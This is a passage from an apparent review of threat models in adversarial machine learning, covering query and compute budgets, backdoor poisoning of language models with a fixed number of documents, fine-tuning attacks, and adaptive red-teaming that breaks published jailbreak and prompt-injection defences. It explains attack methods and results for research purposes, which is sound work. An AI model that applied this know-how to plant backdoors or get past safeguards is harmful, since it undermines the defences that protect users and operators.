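| Number of queries | Evasion papers that need it | Model-stealing papers that need it | Participants who allow it |
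|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 36.5% |
| Fewer than 100 | 2 | 5 | 15.5% |
| 100 to 1,000 | 8 | 9 | 4.8% |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 1 | 16 | 7.4% |
| More than 100,000 | 0 | 10 | 1.1% |
| Unlimited | – | – | 15.6% |
| No answer | – | – | 19.1% |

Most of the papers fall in the middle rows, where few real systems do. Comparing row with row exaggerates the mismatch, though, because an attack that needs 1,000 queries also works on every system that allows more. The last three limits together account for 24% of participants. Cutting the requirement to 100 queries raises the figure only to 29%, and an attack that needs just a handful might fit as many as 44%. Grosse and colleagues recommend keeping the number of queries as low as possible, ideally below 100. They also point out that an operator can easily change a query limit, so a security assessment should not rely on one.

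Counting queries doesn't measure how suspicious they look. Ten thousand unusual requests from one account in an afternoon are easy to spot, but the same requests spread over a year and a hundred accounts may not be. Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, compared attackers' queries with ordinary use and found that existing evasion attacks stand out so clearly that simple detection can stop some of them before they start, though they accept that this may not work for every application. The usual rules also don't penalize attackers for being noticed, so the people who designed existing attacks had no reason to make them hard to detect.

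### Poisoning by share and by number

Grosse and colleagues drew on an earlier survey of poisoning research, in which the attacker alters 10% to 30% of the training data in 13 of the 16 papers on ordinary poisoning and more in the other three. In the 32 backdoor papers, he alters 10% to 30% in 20 and less in the rest. By contrast, 30.3% of the participants in their own survey use no public data, and 20.4% get some, but less than 10%, of their data from public sources. Even these figures overstate what an attacker could alter, because he would seldom control all the public data that a company collects.

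Large language models can train on hundreds of billions of tokens, so an attacker would seem unable to write enough poison to reach such percentages. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether the attacker needs to poison a fixed percentage of the data. They trained 72 models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They trained every size on about 20 tokens per parameter, and the two smallest also on half and double that amount. Each data set included 100, 250 or 500 documents that taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

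The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250. The documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens.

| | Smallest model | Largest model |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 600 million | 13 billion |
| Training data | 12 billion tokens | 260 billion tokens |
| Share taken up by 250 documents | 0.0035% | 0.00016% |
| Documents in 0.1% of the data | about 7,100 | about 155,000 |

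The last row uses the 0.1% assumed in one earlier study. A researcher who expressed the budget as a percentage would have concluded that poisoning the larger model takes over twenty times as much work, but the attacker needs the same 250 documents for both. When the budget is counted in documents, larger models are no safer, and they may be easier to poison because their developers collect text from more places.

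This is consistent with the theorem in the 2016 survey by Papernot and colleagues, which limits the attacker's share of the examples. The theorem concerns the model's overall error rate, which a backdoor hardly affects because ordinary inputs do not contain the trigger.

The experiments are also limited, because gibberish is easy to measure but does little harm, and companies now train models much larger than 13 billion parameters. A second set of experiments continued training an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters, using a trigger that made it switch from English to German. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than the percentage. However, further training on clean data slowly weakened this backdoor, and packing many poisoned examples into each batch made the attack less efficient. Souly and colleagues suspect the model needs a certain number of separate training steps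 on poisoned data.

The figure of 250 documents also doesn't account for how the attacker gets them into the training data. If a company's crawler collects one in ten of the pages the attacker publishes, and its filters discard half of those, the attacker would have to publish 5,000 pages. The experiments measured how many documents have to reach the model, so a threat model should specify whether its number refers to documents published or documents used in training.

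A percentage can also make an attacker's task look easier than it is. Eykholt and colleagues examined a paper in which a hospital staff member hides improper access to patients' records from a detection model. In one version of the attack, the staff member needs to see 30% of a week's access logs, or about 24,700 requests. Eykholt and colleagues estimate that a doctor who works every day of the week would see about 140.

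### Computing power

Attacks that use the same number of queries can need very different amounts of computing. *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) gives figures for attacks on Llama 3.1 8B. By those figures, one step of GCG, the gradient search, takes as much computing as generating about 87 answers of 256 tokens each. One step of PAIR takes as much as 26 answers, and one step of AutoDAN as much as 420. A comparison that gives every attack ten steps therefore gives some of them far more computing than others.

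Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, propose measuring all attacks in FLOPs. Running a model with $N$ parameters on $L$ tokens takes about

$$C \approx 2NL$$

operations, so a 250-token answer from an eight-billion-parameter model takes about 4 trillion. Computing gradients adds roughly twice that amount per token. For each attack, they add up the cost of running the target, any attacking model and the judge, then plot the attack success rate against the average cost per request. One of their summary figures is the cost at which an attack first succeeds on half of the requests.

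The curves show differences in compute that are not visible in a success rate. Within ten queries, a set of ready-made jailbreak templates succeeded on 99% of requests to the smallest of the three Qwen2.5 models tested and 94% of requests to the largest. But the compute needed to succeed on half of the requests nearly tripled between those two models, from 8.2 to 22.8 trillion operations. With GCG, it rose twentyfold. The compute needed also varied by up to five times between categories of harm on the same model, so an average may be of little use to an attacker who wants only one category.

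But larger models take more computing to run even if they are no harder to fool. The largest Qwen2.5 model has fourteen times as many parameters as the smallest, which probably accounts for much of the twentyfold rise. A developer could increase the computing needed for an attack just by making the model less efficient. When the target runs on a company's servers, the company does the computing needed to run the model, and the attacker pays whatever the company charges.

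The absolute figures also need care. The paper's formula and reported prompt lengths imply that one GCG step against an eight-billion-parameter model should take at least 168 trillion operations, but the paper lists only 59 trillion for GCG to reach half of the requests on a model of that size. Comparisons between models under the same attack are probably more reliable than the totals.

One of those comparisons shows why a single compute figure cannot measure a model's security. Extra safety training made Qwen3-4B harder to attack with PAIR, which only exchanges messages with the model, but easier to attack with GCG, which needs its parameters. The compute PAIR needed to succeed on half of the requests rose from 31.3 to 44.8 trillion operations, while GCG's success rate within ten queries rose from 36% to 67%.

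### Money and people's time

*Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service* (2026), which studies attacks that slow down a language-model service, converts effort into dollars. For an attacker who prepares prompts on his own machine, the cost is computing time × average power × the price of electricity. For one who experiments through a paid interface, it is

$$\sum_j \left(H_{i,j}\,p_i + H_{o,j}\,p_o\right),$$

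where $H_{i,j}$ and $H_{o,j}$ are the input and output tokens in attempt $j$, and $p_i$ and $p_o$ are their prices.

The estimated cost of an attack can vary several-fold depending on which expenses are counted. Ehghaghi and colleagues needed between 3 and 10 hours on one graphics card to run GCG against 200 requests. If the card draws 350 watts and electricity costs 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity for ten hours costs about 53 cents. Renting the card for that time at an assumed dollar an hour would cost $10, or five cents per request. A budget in dollars also goes out of date, since an attacker can do more with the same money whenever computing gets cheaper or a provider cuts its prices.

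Neither sum includes wages. Apruzzese and colleagues found that 27% of the papers they reviewed do not mention cost, and that those that measure it often leave out human time and expertise. They suggest estimating the effort from the history of changes to an attack's source code, though they admit this is imperfect. They also quote the head of AI at Sophos, a security company, who considers the optimisation cheap compared with building a tool that can produce varied attacks without leaving an obvious mark.

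Carlini and colleagues report one of the few figures for human time: the team that tested the defences published at a leading machine learning conference in 2018 spent five times as long rebuilding them as attacking them. Releasing a defence's code saves the next attacker most of that rebuilding time. This makes the defence look weaker than one whose code is private, although the attacker may need only a few more weeks to break the second one.

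An attacker's expertise is harder to measure than their hours. In the survey by Grosse and colleagues, 37.8% of participants relied on a specialist in their system's subject area, so an attacker may need such knowledge too. A threat model that allows "one week of work" should also specify the expertise of the person doing the work.

### Fine-tuning

Developers turn a general language model into an assistant by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. An attacker may add poisoned examples to that set. Souly and colleagues tried this on Llama 3.1 8B, using a trigger that made the model comply with harmful requests. Success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, regardless of how much clean data the set contained. They also ran some of the experiments on GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service.

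An attacker who has downloaded an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can obtain, can choose all the training examples himself without having to get any past the developer. His budget consists of data and training steps. A limit on steps means little without the batch size, the number of examples processed in each step. One thousand examples take about 31 steps in batches of 32, as in the experiments by Souly and colleagues, but 125 steps in batches of eight. A claim that a model resists 100 steps of harmful training could therefore cover anything from a few hundred examples to many thousands. The learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the model, also matters.

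The computation required is unlikely to stop an attacker who can train the model. Training a model with $N$ parameters takes about $6N$ operations per token, counting both the forward and backward passes. Training an eight-billion-parameter model on 1,000 examples of 500 tokens each therefore takes about 24,000 trillion operations, roughly the same as 73 steps of GCG. The attacker has to rerun GCG for most new requests, whereas the changes made by training remain in the model.

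Attackers can also get training data cheaply. Souly and colleagues, for example, had jailbroken models write the harmful answers for their training set. A threat model for an open-weight release should therefore state how many examples the attacker has and where they come from, along with the numbers of training steps, batch sizes and learning rates the researchers tried. The developer cannot enforce any of these limits, because the attacker trains the model on their own computer.

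### Should a threat model limit computing power?

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, argue that it is not meaningful to limit an attacker's computing power artificially, for example to fewer than several thousand attack iterations. A defence that takes ten seconds to break is no more robust than one that takes one second, if both fail equally often. In a later guide, Carlini and colleagues likewise tell researchers to assume an "infinitely thorough" adversary, who will spend as long as it takes to find the best attack.

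One of the defences Athalye and colleagues tested relied on a false assumption about how much computation an attack would need. It resized and padded each image at random, and its inventors dismissed an attack on a larger set of these random changes as "computationally impossible". Under their own strongest attack, the classifier still labelled 32.8% of images correctly. Athalye and colleagues estimated the average effect from a sample of the changes, which takes much less computation than trying them all, and accuracy fell to zero.

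Cryptographers assume that an attacker's computing power is limited, but they leave an enormous margin. Each extra bit in a key doubles the number of keys an attacker must try and adds almost nothing to the user's work. Trying every 128-bit key at a billion billion guesses a second would take about ten trillion years. If a machine learning defence makes an attack take ten or even twenty times as much computation, someone with a few rented graphics cards can still run it.

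Ehghaghi and colleagues disagree. They borrow the security idea of a "work factor", the effort needed to break a system, and argue that a defender should aim to make attacks too expensive for realistic attackers, since perfect robustness is unnecessary. Apruzzese and colleagues also want every threat model to include costs for the attacker and the defender. Eykholt and colleagues quote the sentence about artificial limits and dispute it, saying it makes researchers test a model in isolation, where a defence has to be almost perfect. All 31 evasion defences in an IBM toolbox either filter inputs or improve the model's performance on altered ones. A real company can also watch for suspicious behaviour and close an account.

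Raff, Benaroch and Farris, in *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, put the economic argument into a formula. Let $A$ be the accuracy of an ordinary model, $z$ the accuracy lost by making it robust, and $p$ the share of inputs that come from attackers. An ordinary error costs $c_n$, and a successful attack costs $c_a$. They assume that every attack fools the ordinary model, while the robust one makes errors on attackers' inputs only as often as on other inputs. Leaving aside the cost of training, the robust model is worth having if

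$$c_a\,p\,(A - z) > c_n\,(1-p)\,z.$$

When both kinds of error cost the same, this reduces to $pA > z$. For a model with 95% accuracy and attackers behind 1% of its inputs, the robust version is worthwhile only if it loses less than 0.95 percentage points of accuracy. If attackers send only one input in 10,000 and robustness lowers accuracy by five points, a successful attack has to cost more than 555 times as much as an ordinary mistake. Raff and colleagues conclude that most companies should not build robust models. They make an exception for cases such as fraud, where a criminal may move the money beyond recovery but an honest customer might return it.

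Goodfellow's calculation for image classifiers also weighted accuracy by the share of attackers, but did not assign a loss to each error. Both calculations treat that share as fixed. In practice, attackers who learn that a loan system is easy to fool will send it more applications, so leaving a model undefended can raise $p$. Attacks may also need little computing after the first success, because a jailbreak that took a day of computing to find can be used a thousand times or given away.

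A company has to decide which risks to deal with first, and it cannot do that if it assumes an attacker with unlimited resources. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 139 practitioners and found some real cases of evasion and poisoning, but the practitioners seemed more worried about ordinary security threats. That is a sound reason for a company to spend its money on those threats instead, though it does not support a paper's claim that a defence works.

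Authors could resolve much of the dispute by separating limits that a defender can enforce from limits that are only assumed. The company that sells the email assistant can enforce the limit of ten messages per mailbox by refusing the eleventh, but it can't limit the attacker's trial runs on his own copies of the models. It could instead report how the leak rate changes as testers make more trial runs. Carlini and colleagues similarly recommend doubling the number of attack iterations to see whether the success rate rises. If it does, the reported rate depends on when the testers stopped.

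## Attackers who adapt to the defence

Once designers publish or deploy a defence, an attacker can study it and choose an attack to suit it. Athalye and colleagues define an adaptive attack as one constructed after the defence has been completely specified, using knowledge of the defence and limited only by the threat model. According to the survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021), adaptive attacks generally use the same tools as other attacks, but are adaptive because they aim to get past a particular defence. If the designers then change the defence, they need a new adaptive attack to test it, because the old one targeted the previous design.

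Many papers instead use a static test set, a fixed collection of known attacks that researchers reuse for every defence. Such a collection can be very large. For example, the benchmark in *Breaking Agent Backbones* (2025) draws on 194,331 crowdsourced attacks. A static test set takes little effort to run, and it makes defences easy to compare because they all face the same inputs.

### Why a fixed list gives only a lower bound

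Suppose the threat model permits a set of attacks $T$, and a test set $L$ contains some of them. Let $s_i(a)$ be 1 if attack $a$ succeeds on target $i$ and 0 if it fails. If a target counts as lost when any attack beats it, then over $n$ targets

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{a \in L} s_i(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{a \in T} s_i(a).$$

A test measures how often at least one attack from a fixed list succeeds, whereas a security claim is about how often any attack available to the attacker would succeed. Adding an attack to the list can turn a failure against a target into a success but never the reverse, so the measured rate is a lower bound on what the attacker can achieve. The two rates are equal only if the list contains a successful attack for every target that has one, and even a list of 194,331 attacks may lack one that works against a defence invented last month.

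Like the fixed list, an adaptive test gives only a lower bound on the true rate, since no tester can try everything in $T$, but its bound is usually much closer. A defence that fails on the fixed list has therefore failed, but one that passes may still be vulnerable to other attacks in $T$.

Designers can also unintentionally widen the gap between a model's robustness to known attacks and its robustness to the worst case. In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) treat standard attacks as a stand-in for the true worst case and warn that a model may improve only against those attacks. A team that keeps adjusting its defence until the known attacks fail is selecting for this kind of improvement. Uesato and colleagues used gradient-free search methods to reduce the accuracy of several recent image defences to near zero.

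### Nine image defences in 2018

In 2018 the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the main machine learning conferences, accepted nine papers that claimed robustness to a white-box attacker without a mathematical proof. Athalye and colleagues attacked all nine. (The authors of one had told them that they meant it as a way of detecting adversarial examples and not as a defence.)

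Seven of the nine defences relied on what Athalye and colleagues call obfuscated gradients. The usual attack on an image classifier follows the gradient towards an error, and these defences left it no useful gradient. In some, one step of the calculation changed in jumps rather than smoothly. Others added randomness, or made the calculation so long that the gradient shrank to almost nothing or became extremely large. Images that fooled the classifier still existed, but the attack could no longer find them.

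Thermometer encoding is a defence that replaces each colour value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros. A tiny change in colour either flips a digit or does nothing, which leaves no gradient for an attacker to follow. Athalye and colleagues adapted their attack by keeping the real encoding when they calculated the classifier's answer, but treating the digits as if they changed smoothly when they calculated the gradient. This gradient was slightly wrong at each step but accurate enough to guide the attack. The defence's designers had reported 50% accuracy under attack, and the adapted attack reduced it to 0%.

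| Defence | Accuracy under attack, as reported by its designers | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | 80% | 30% |
| Altering the image before classification, for example by rebuilding it from patches of clean images | over 60% | 0% |
| Resizing and padding at random | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend, which replaces the image with a similar but more probable one | 46% | 9% |

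Adversarial training means training a classifier on adversarial examples generated against it as it learns. With adversarial training alone, a classifier kept 47% accuracy under Athalye and colleagues' attacks within the same limit. Combining it with thermometer encoding made the classifier weaker, because the designers had generated their training examples with an attack that did not work properly.

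Their own results suggested that their direct attack was weak. It used full knowledge of the combined defence but cut the defence's accuracy only to 80%, while adversarial examples made on a different model cut it to 67%. An attacker can always ignore extra knowledge, so a well-made direct attack would have done at least as well as those examples. Athalye and colleagues list other signs of this problem, such as an attack that still fails when it may change the image without limit.

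Two of the nine defences, both forms of adversarial training, held up. One had been tested with a strong attack by its designers, who then claimed only 16% accuracy for it.

Athalye and colleagues kept their attacks within each paper's threat model, so that a success would show the paper's claim to be wrong. They remark that it is often easy to fool a defence with invisible changes that its threat model does not allow. The 2021 survey describes an attack that uses such changes. The "Shadow Attack" makes changes that people cannot see but that exceed the limit of a defence's mathematical guarantee, and it causes the defence to certify the wrong answer. The guarantee remains true because it never covered changes of that size.

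The stated threat models made it possible to show that the defences had failed. Each paper had already specified what the attacker could know and do, so nobody could object that the attacker had known too much or changed the image too far. Only one result remained open to argument, and it concerned a less clear point. The designers of the image alterations had attributed much of their success to random choices that the attacker could not see. Athalye and colleagues let their attacker know how the defence made those choices but not their outcomes. After corresponding with the designers, they acknowledged that the defence might be stronger against an attacker who did not know exactly how it rebuilt images from patches.

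### Thirteen more in 2020

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) estimated that the share of defences tested against adaptive attacks rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by the time they wrote. They then chose thirteen defences recently accepted at leading conferences, attacked each under the threat model it claimed, and defeated every one. Most added no robustness, since their accuracy under attack fell to that of an ordinary model. All but one of the teams that designed the defences acknowledged that the attacks worked, and the remaining team did not reply.

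Almost all the designers of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues studied had tried adaptive attacks themselves. A common mistake was to reuse an attack that had broken an earlier defence without changing it to suit the new one, so the attack was no longer adaptive. Other teams had set the attack to maximise the wrong quantity, so even a perfect search would not have fooled the classifier. Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques, and their attacks were simpler than the ones in the original papers. One of the defences deliberately destroyed the gradient, two years after Athalye and colleagues had shown that attackers could get around this.

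They conclude that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, since no single strategy would have worked on all thirteen defences. They argue that the ideas behind the defences need support from a strong adaptive test, not that the ideas are worthless. *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning* (2024) credits their guidelines with greatly reducing the number of poor defences that attract attention.

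### Twelve language model defences in 2025

Research on language models did not adopt the earlier practice of testing defences against attackers who adapt to them. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., October 2025; USENIX Security 2026), by a team from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations, criticises papers on jailbreaks and prompt injection for mostly reusing old prompts or running general-purpose attacks with little compute. It calls this strictly worse than the state of adversarial machine learning a decade earlier. The team tested twelve defences and achieved attack success rates above 90% against most of them, although the designers of the majority had reported rates near zero.

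The study describes three levels of access. The attacker may have everything inside the model, or may see only its output scores, or only its final output. It uses four kinds of attacker, which all work by proposing an attack, scoring the result and improving on it:

- Gradient search calculates which tokens to change. The researchers used it on only one defence, because they consider it unreliable for text.
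- Reinforcement learning trains a language model to write attacks by rewarding it for those that come close to working.
- Evolutionary search keeps a pool of attempts, has one language model rewrite the promising ones and another grade them, and stops after 800 queries.
- More than 500 people took part in a competition with $20,000 in prizes.

Eight of the defences were tested with the evolutionary search on AgentDojo, the benchmark for assistants that use tools. The search succeeded 96% of the time against MetaSecAlign, which is itself a language model trained to resist prompt injection. The table gives results for the other seven defences with two of the underlying models. "Fixed" is the success rate of a standard attack text included in the benchmark.

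| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed | GPT-5 Mini, search | Users' tasks completed by Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting (marks trusted text) | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching (repeats the user's request) | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI (detector) | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% | 39% |
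| PIGuard (detector) | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% | 39% |
| PromptGuard (detector) | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% | 72% |
| Model Armor (detector) | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% | 59% |
| MELON (runs the assistant twice and compares) | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% | 58% |

The results for GPT-5 Mini show why a static test can mislead. The fixed attack never worked in any of the eight settings, even with no defence, so a designer who tested a useless filter on this model could have reported an attack success rate of 0%. In the same settings, the search succeeded between 47% and 81% of the time.

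The table also shows that "broken" covers a range of results. PIGuard cut the search's success rate on Gemini by about 30 percentage points, but Gemini then completed barely half as many of its users' tasks as it did without the defence. PromptGuard had almost no effect on either measure.

Attacks on three of the remaining four defences succeeded between 96% and 100% of the time. The last defence, Data Sentinel, checks whether outside text distracts a model from repeating a secret word. The attacker had to get past this check and also make the assistant do a different task. The assistant did that task with more than 80% accuracy, about as well as with no defence.

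The researchers compared people with the search on 29 combinations of task, model and defence. Each combination was beaten by at least one participant, while the search succeeded on 69% of them. The people had an advantage, since up to 500 of them worked on a problem that the search attempted once. Of the three participants who tried all 29, the best succeeded on 75% and the other two did worse than the search.

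Nasr and colleagues state the main limits of their study. They gave the attacker ample computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence works, not how much computing power it takes to break. They used different benchmarks and attacks for different defences, so a reader cannot rank the twelve by their results. They also left out defences in which the assistant plans its actions before it reads any untrusted text, because in most of their test cases planted instructions could not then change the plan. Such defences suit fewer tasks. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) examine a related family of defences, in which fixed rules outside the model control what the assistant may do. They note that several of these systems reportedly nearly eliminate attacks on AgentDojo.

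### Did the attacks stay within the rules?

The 2018 and 2020 teams both said that they attacked each defence under the threat model its designers claimed. Nasr and colleagues do not say this about the twelve defences they attacked. Their summary of the experiments lists the benchmark and the kind of attack for each defence, but not the level of access used or the attacker the designers had in mind.

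In several cases the attack looks fair. StruQ trains the model to ignore instructions in data, and the researchers tested it in its designers' own set-up, where the attacker adds text to the data and tries to make the model print a fixed phrase. With Data Sentinel, the attacker could see how likely the detecting model was to repeat the secret word. GCG, a gradient search that the designers had used in their own tests, needs much more access than that.

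Other cases are less clear. In the tests of the four detectors, the search received the detector's confidence score after every attempt. An attacker could get these scores by running a copy of a publicly available detector, but Model Armor is proprietary, and Google does not have to disclose its scores. MELON relies on a hidden prompt and assumes the attacker does not know it. With Llama 3.3 70B as the underlying model, the search succeeded 76% of the time without being told about MELON and 95% when it had the paper and the code. The 76% figure is the fairer test of a defence that assumes the attacker lacks this knowledge, and it is still a poor result for MELON.

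The competition partly addresses the worry, because participants did not know which defences they faced, or whether they faced any. But they could watch the assistant's reasoning and actions as it dealt with their text, which a stranger sending an email cannot do. To get the same view, the stranger would need access to a similar assistant and time to practise on it.

Nasr and colleagues set out to show that the usual tests give misleading results, and they did. Whether each attack also refutes a published claim depends on what the defence's designers had promised, so a reader has to check twelve separate papers. In 2018, it was clear before the attacks began which claims a successful attack would refute.

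### Fifteen rounds instead of one

In all these studies, the attacker makes more attempts than a static test includes and also learns from them. Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) measured these two differences separately in *Adaptive Adversaries*, a benchmark listed at ICML 2026.

In each of 21 scenarios, a language model does a job such as sorting support tickets or reviewing code, and an attacker controls part of its input. A program checks the output for a forbidden result, such as a protected password. The attacker is another language model, which gets up to 15 rounds. The attacker's input includes its earlier attempts, the replies and the checker's verdicts, but the defending model starts each round without that history, as if the attacker had opened a new session. Three models each played both roles, for a total of 945 contests.

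| Rounds allowed | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 5.1% |
| 5 | 4.1% | 3.8% | 7.3% |
| 10 | 7.3% | 6.7% | 13.0% |
| 15 | 7.9% | 9.5% | 16.8% |

(The conference abstract gives slightly higher figures for 15 rounds, from 8.3% to 19.0%.) A test that stopped after the first round would have given two of the models perfect scores and made all three look equally safe for practical purposes.

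The attackers' success in the table might come from having 15 attempts rather than from learning between them. To test whether learning matters, Jain and colleagues gave every attacker 15 attempts on three of the scenarios. Attackers who could see the results of earlier attempts won 13 of 36 contests, and those who could not won none. With only 36 contests, the second group's true success rate could still be nearly 10%, but the difference between the groups is far too large to be chance.

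The researchers also compiled the inputs from 62 contests that the attacker had won into a fixed list and sent them, unchanged, to all three models. These attacks worked 67% of the time against the model that had originally lost and 12% of the time against the other two. Most of them worked only against the model they were developed for, so a developer who used the list to test a different model would have seen a reassuringly low success rate.

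### The case against adaptive testing

One objection to adaptive testing is that it has no natural end. A fixed list of tests ends after the last item, but an adaptive tester can always try another attack. In the benchmark by Jain and colleagues, attack success against GPT-5.4 rose by almost half between rounds 10 and 15, and the researchers stopped there to save computing. Nasr and colleagues accept that no experiment can prove a defence robust, and say that the most researchers can do is try hard to break it and fail.

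Static tests, like adaptive ones, have no natural end point and just stop earlier, but a paper can report whether the attack success rate was still rising when testing stopped. Athalye and colleagues also borrow a rule from ordinary machine learning, where researchers set some data aside for a final test. Designers may attack their own defence as often as they like while they build it, but the evaluation should end with an adaptive attack on the finished version. A company that keeps patching its product will have to keep testing it, which is expensive but common for software.

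The objection that the result depends on who does the testing is harder to answer. In the main experiment by Jain and colleagues, Opus won 17% of its contests as an attacker and GPT-5.4 won 5%. They also ran an open competition in which every attacking program used the same language model, and the programs' success rates still differed by as much as 23 percentage points. Knowing more about the defence does not guarantee a better attack either. When the defending model could remember earlier rounds, an attacker with instructions written for that situation won 8 of 54 contests, while one with instructions written for a model without memory won 17. A defence can therefore look strong because its tester was weak, and one that experts have studied for a month will look worse than one that nobody has tried to break.

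The attacker's skill matters only when an attack fails, because a successful attack within the threat model counts against the claim whoever found it. Readers can judge how much to discount failed attacks if the paper says who tried and for how long. Nasr and colleagues advise designers to spend some time attacking their own defence by hand, since they know it best, and to make it easy for others to try. *AutoAdvExBench*, by Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, measures whether language models can break published image defences on their own. A model that could do this might one day serve as a standard tester, giving every new defence an opponent of the same ability.

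Automated attackers adapt to the scoring as well as to the defence. In the tests of StruQ, the attacker learned to raise its score by repeating a phrase many times, which showed nothing about the defence. Nasr and colleagues therefore checked all their successful attacks by hand.

Adaptive testing may lead researchers to reject defences that are worth having. Most people who try to misuse a chatbot are not experts who can make 800 queries, so a filter that stops copied jailbreaks does some good. Nasr and colleagues agree that detectors block some unsophisticated attacks, and they call detectors a useful but limited part of a defence.

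Their competition gives some evidence of how much defences hinder ordinary attackers, but the results are mixed. On one task, with Gemini 2.5 Pro in its thinking mode, MELON cut the share of successful submissions from 11.1% to 0.4%. On another task, submissions against five of the six models succeeded more often with PromptGuard than without it. These success rates are a crude measure because the prizes rewarded short attacks, and people who had already succeeded kept submitting shorter versions.

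A designer who only wants to stop ordinary attackers can write a threat model in which the attacker copies published attacks without changing them. A static test set would then be the right way to test whether the defence stops such attackers, provided that it contains the attacks they actually copy. It would need frequent updating. Two thirds of the replayed attacks worked again on the model they had first succeeded against, so the test set should include any attack that an expert posts.

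## What reviews of published papers found

Anyone who attacks a defence can stay within its threat model only if the designers wrote one down. Several teams have reviewed published papers to see how researchers describe their attackers. If a paper states its threat model, readers can tell which attacks would refute its claim; otherwise they have to reconstruct the threat model from the experiments. Even a paper that mentions a threat model may use the term without describing an attacker, or describe one that the researchers then ignore in their experiments.

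### Security papers that use machine learning

*Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 30 papers published over ten years at the four leading security conferences. The papers apply machine learning to problems such as detecting malware, network intrusions and online scams. The review checked for ten common mistakes and found that one, an "inappropriate threat model", was at least partly present in more than half of the papers.

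Despite its name, this category includes any paper that ignores attacks on the learning component, such as evasion and poisoning, even if the paper has a section called "threat model". For example, a paper that proposes a malware detector may describe at length who writes malware, how it spreads and what it steals. It still belongs in the category if it never considers whether the malware's author could alter the program to fool the detector or slip samples into its training data. A paper that tests such attacks is excluded from the category even if it has no section called "threat model".

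Two reviewers read each paper independently, then discussed it with a third reviewer present, and gave the authors the benefit of the doubt. Before they settled their disagreements, their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.832, where 1 is perfect agreement and anything above 0.8 counts as reliable. That figure covers all ten mistakes, so it doesn't measure agreement about threat models alone.

The reviewers chose the 30 papers to represent a wide range of topics rather than at random. Even in a random sample, 16 papers out of 30 would have a margin of error of about 18 percentage points. The reviewers could also mark this category as not applying to a paper. If they did so for some of the 30, the mistake is more common among the rest than 16 in 30.

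Arp and colleagues also sent a questionnaire to 135 authors of the reviewed papers, and 49 replied. The respondents agreed most strongly that four mistakes other than flawed threat models occur often in security papers, including testing only in the laboratory. They also did not count flawed threat models among the mistakes that are easy to avoid. That makes sense, because an author can switch to a better performance measure in an afternoon, but considering attacks on the learning component requires designing and running some. Arp and colleagues nevertheless call considering such attacks a mandatory part of security research. They recommend a precise threat model and, in most cases, an attacker who adapts to the system.

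### Threat models that reviewers had to reconstruct

*I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues, 2025), a survey of model stealing, comes closer to measuring how often threat models are missing. The researchers collected 97 papers on copying a model's behaviour and analysed the 47 that attack image classifiers. They tabulated each paper's threat model, but had to infer most of them from the experiments because "only a minor fraction" of the papers had defined one explicitly. They do not give the exact number. Some papers did define a threat model but ran no experiments that followed it, and a reviewer who checked only for a threat model heading would have counted these papers as stating one.

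To compare the papers, Oliynyk and colleagues sorted them by what the attacker knows:

- The attacker's images may come from the same source as the target's training data, from elsewhere in the same field, or from an unrelated field. Some attackers use no real images at all.
- The target may return only a label, a probability for each label, or an explanation of its answer, such as a map of the parts of the image that influenced it.
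- The attacker's copy may have the same architecture as the target or a different one.

These possibilities combine into 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 situations. The most common one contains at most 11 papers, more than half contain three or fewer, and a quarter contain none. Oliynyk and colleagues argue that comparisons between attacks are fair only within the same situation. Suppose one attacker sees only labels for unrelated photographs and builds a copy that agrees with the target on 85% of test images. Another sees full probabilities for images like those in the training data and reaches 90%. The first attack may well be the better method despite its lower score.

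The papers also measured success differently. If $f$ is the target, $g$ the copy, and $y_i$ the correct label of test image $x_i$, the two main measures are

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\,\#\{i : g(x_i) = y_i\}, \qquad \text{fidelity} = \frac{1}{N}\,\#\{i : g(x_i) = f(x_i)\}.$$

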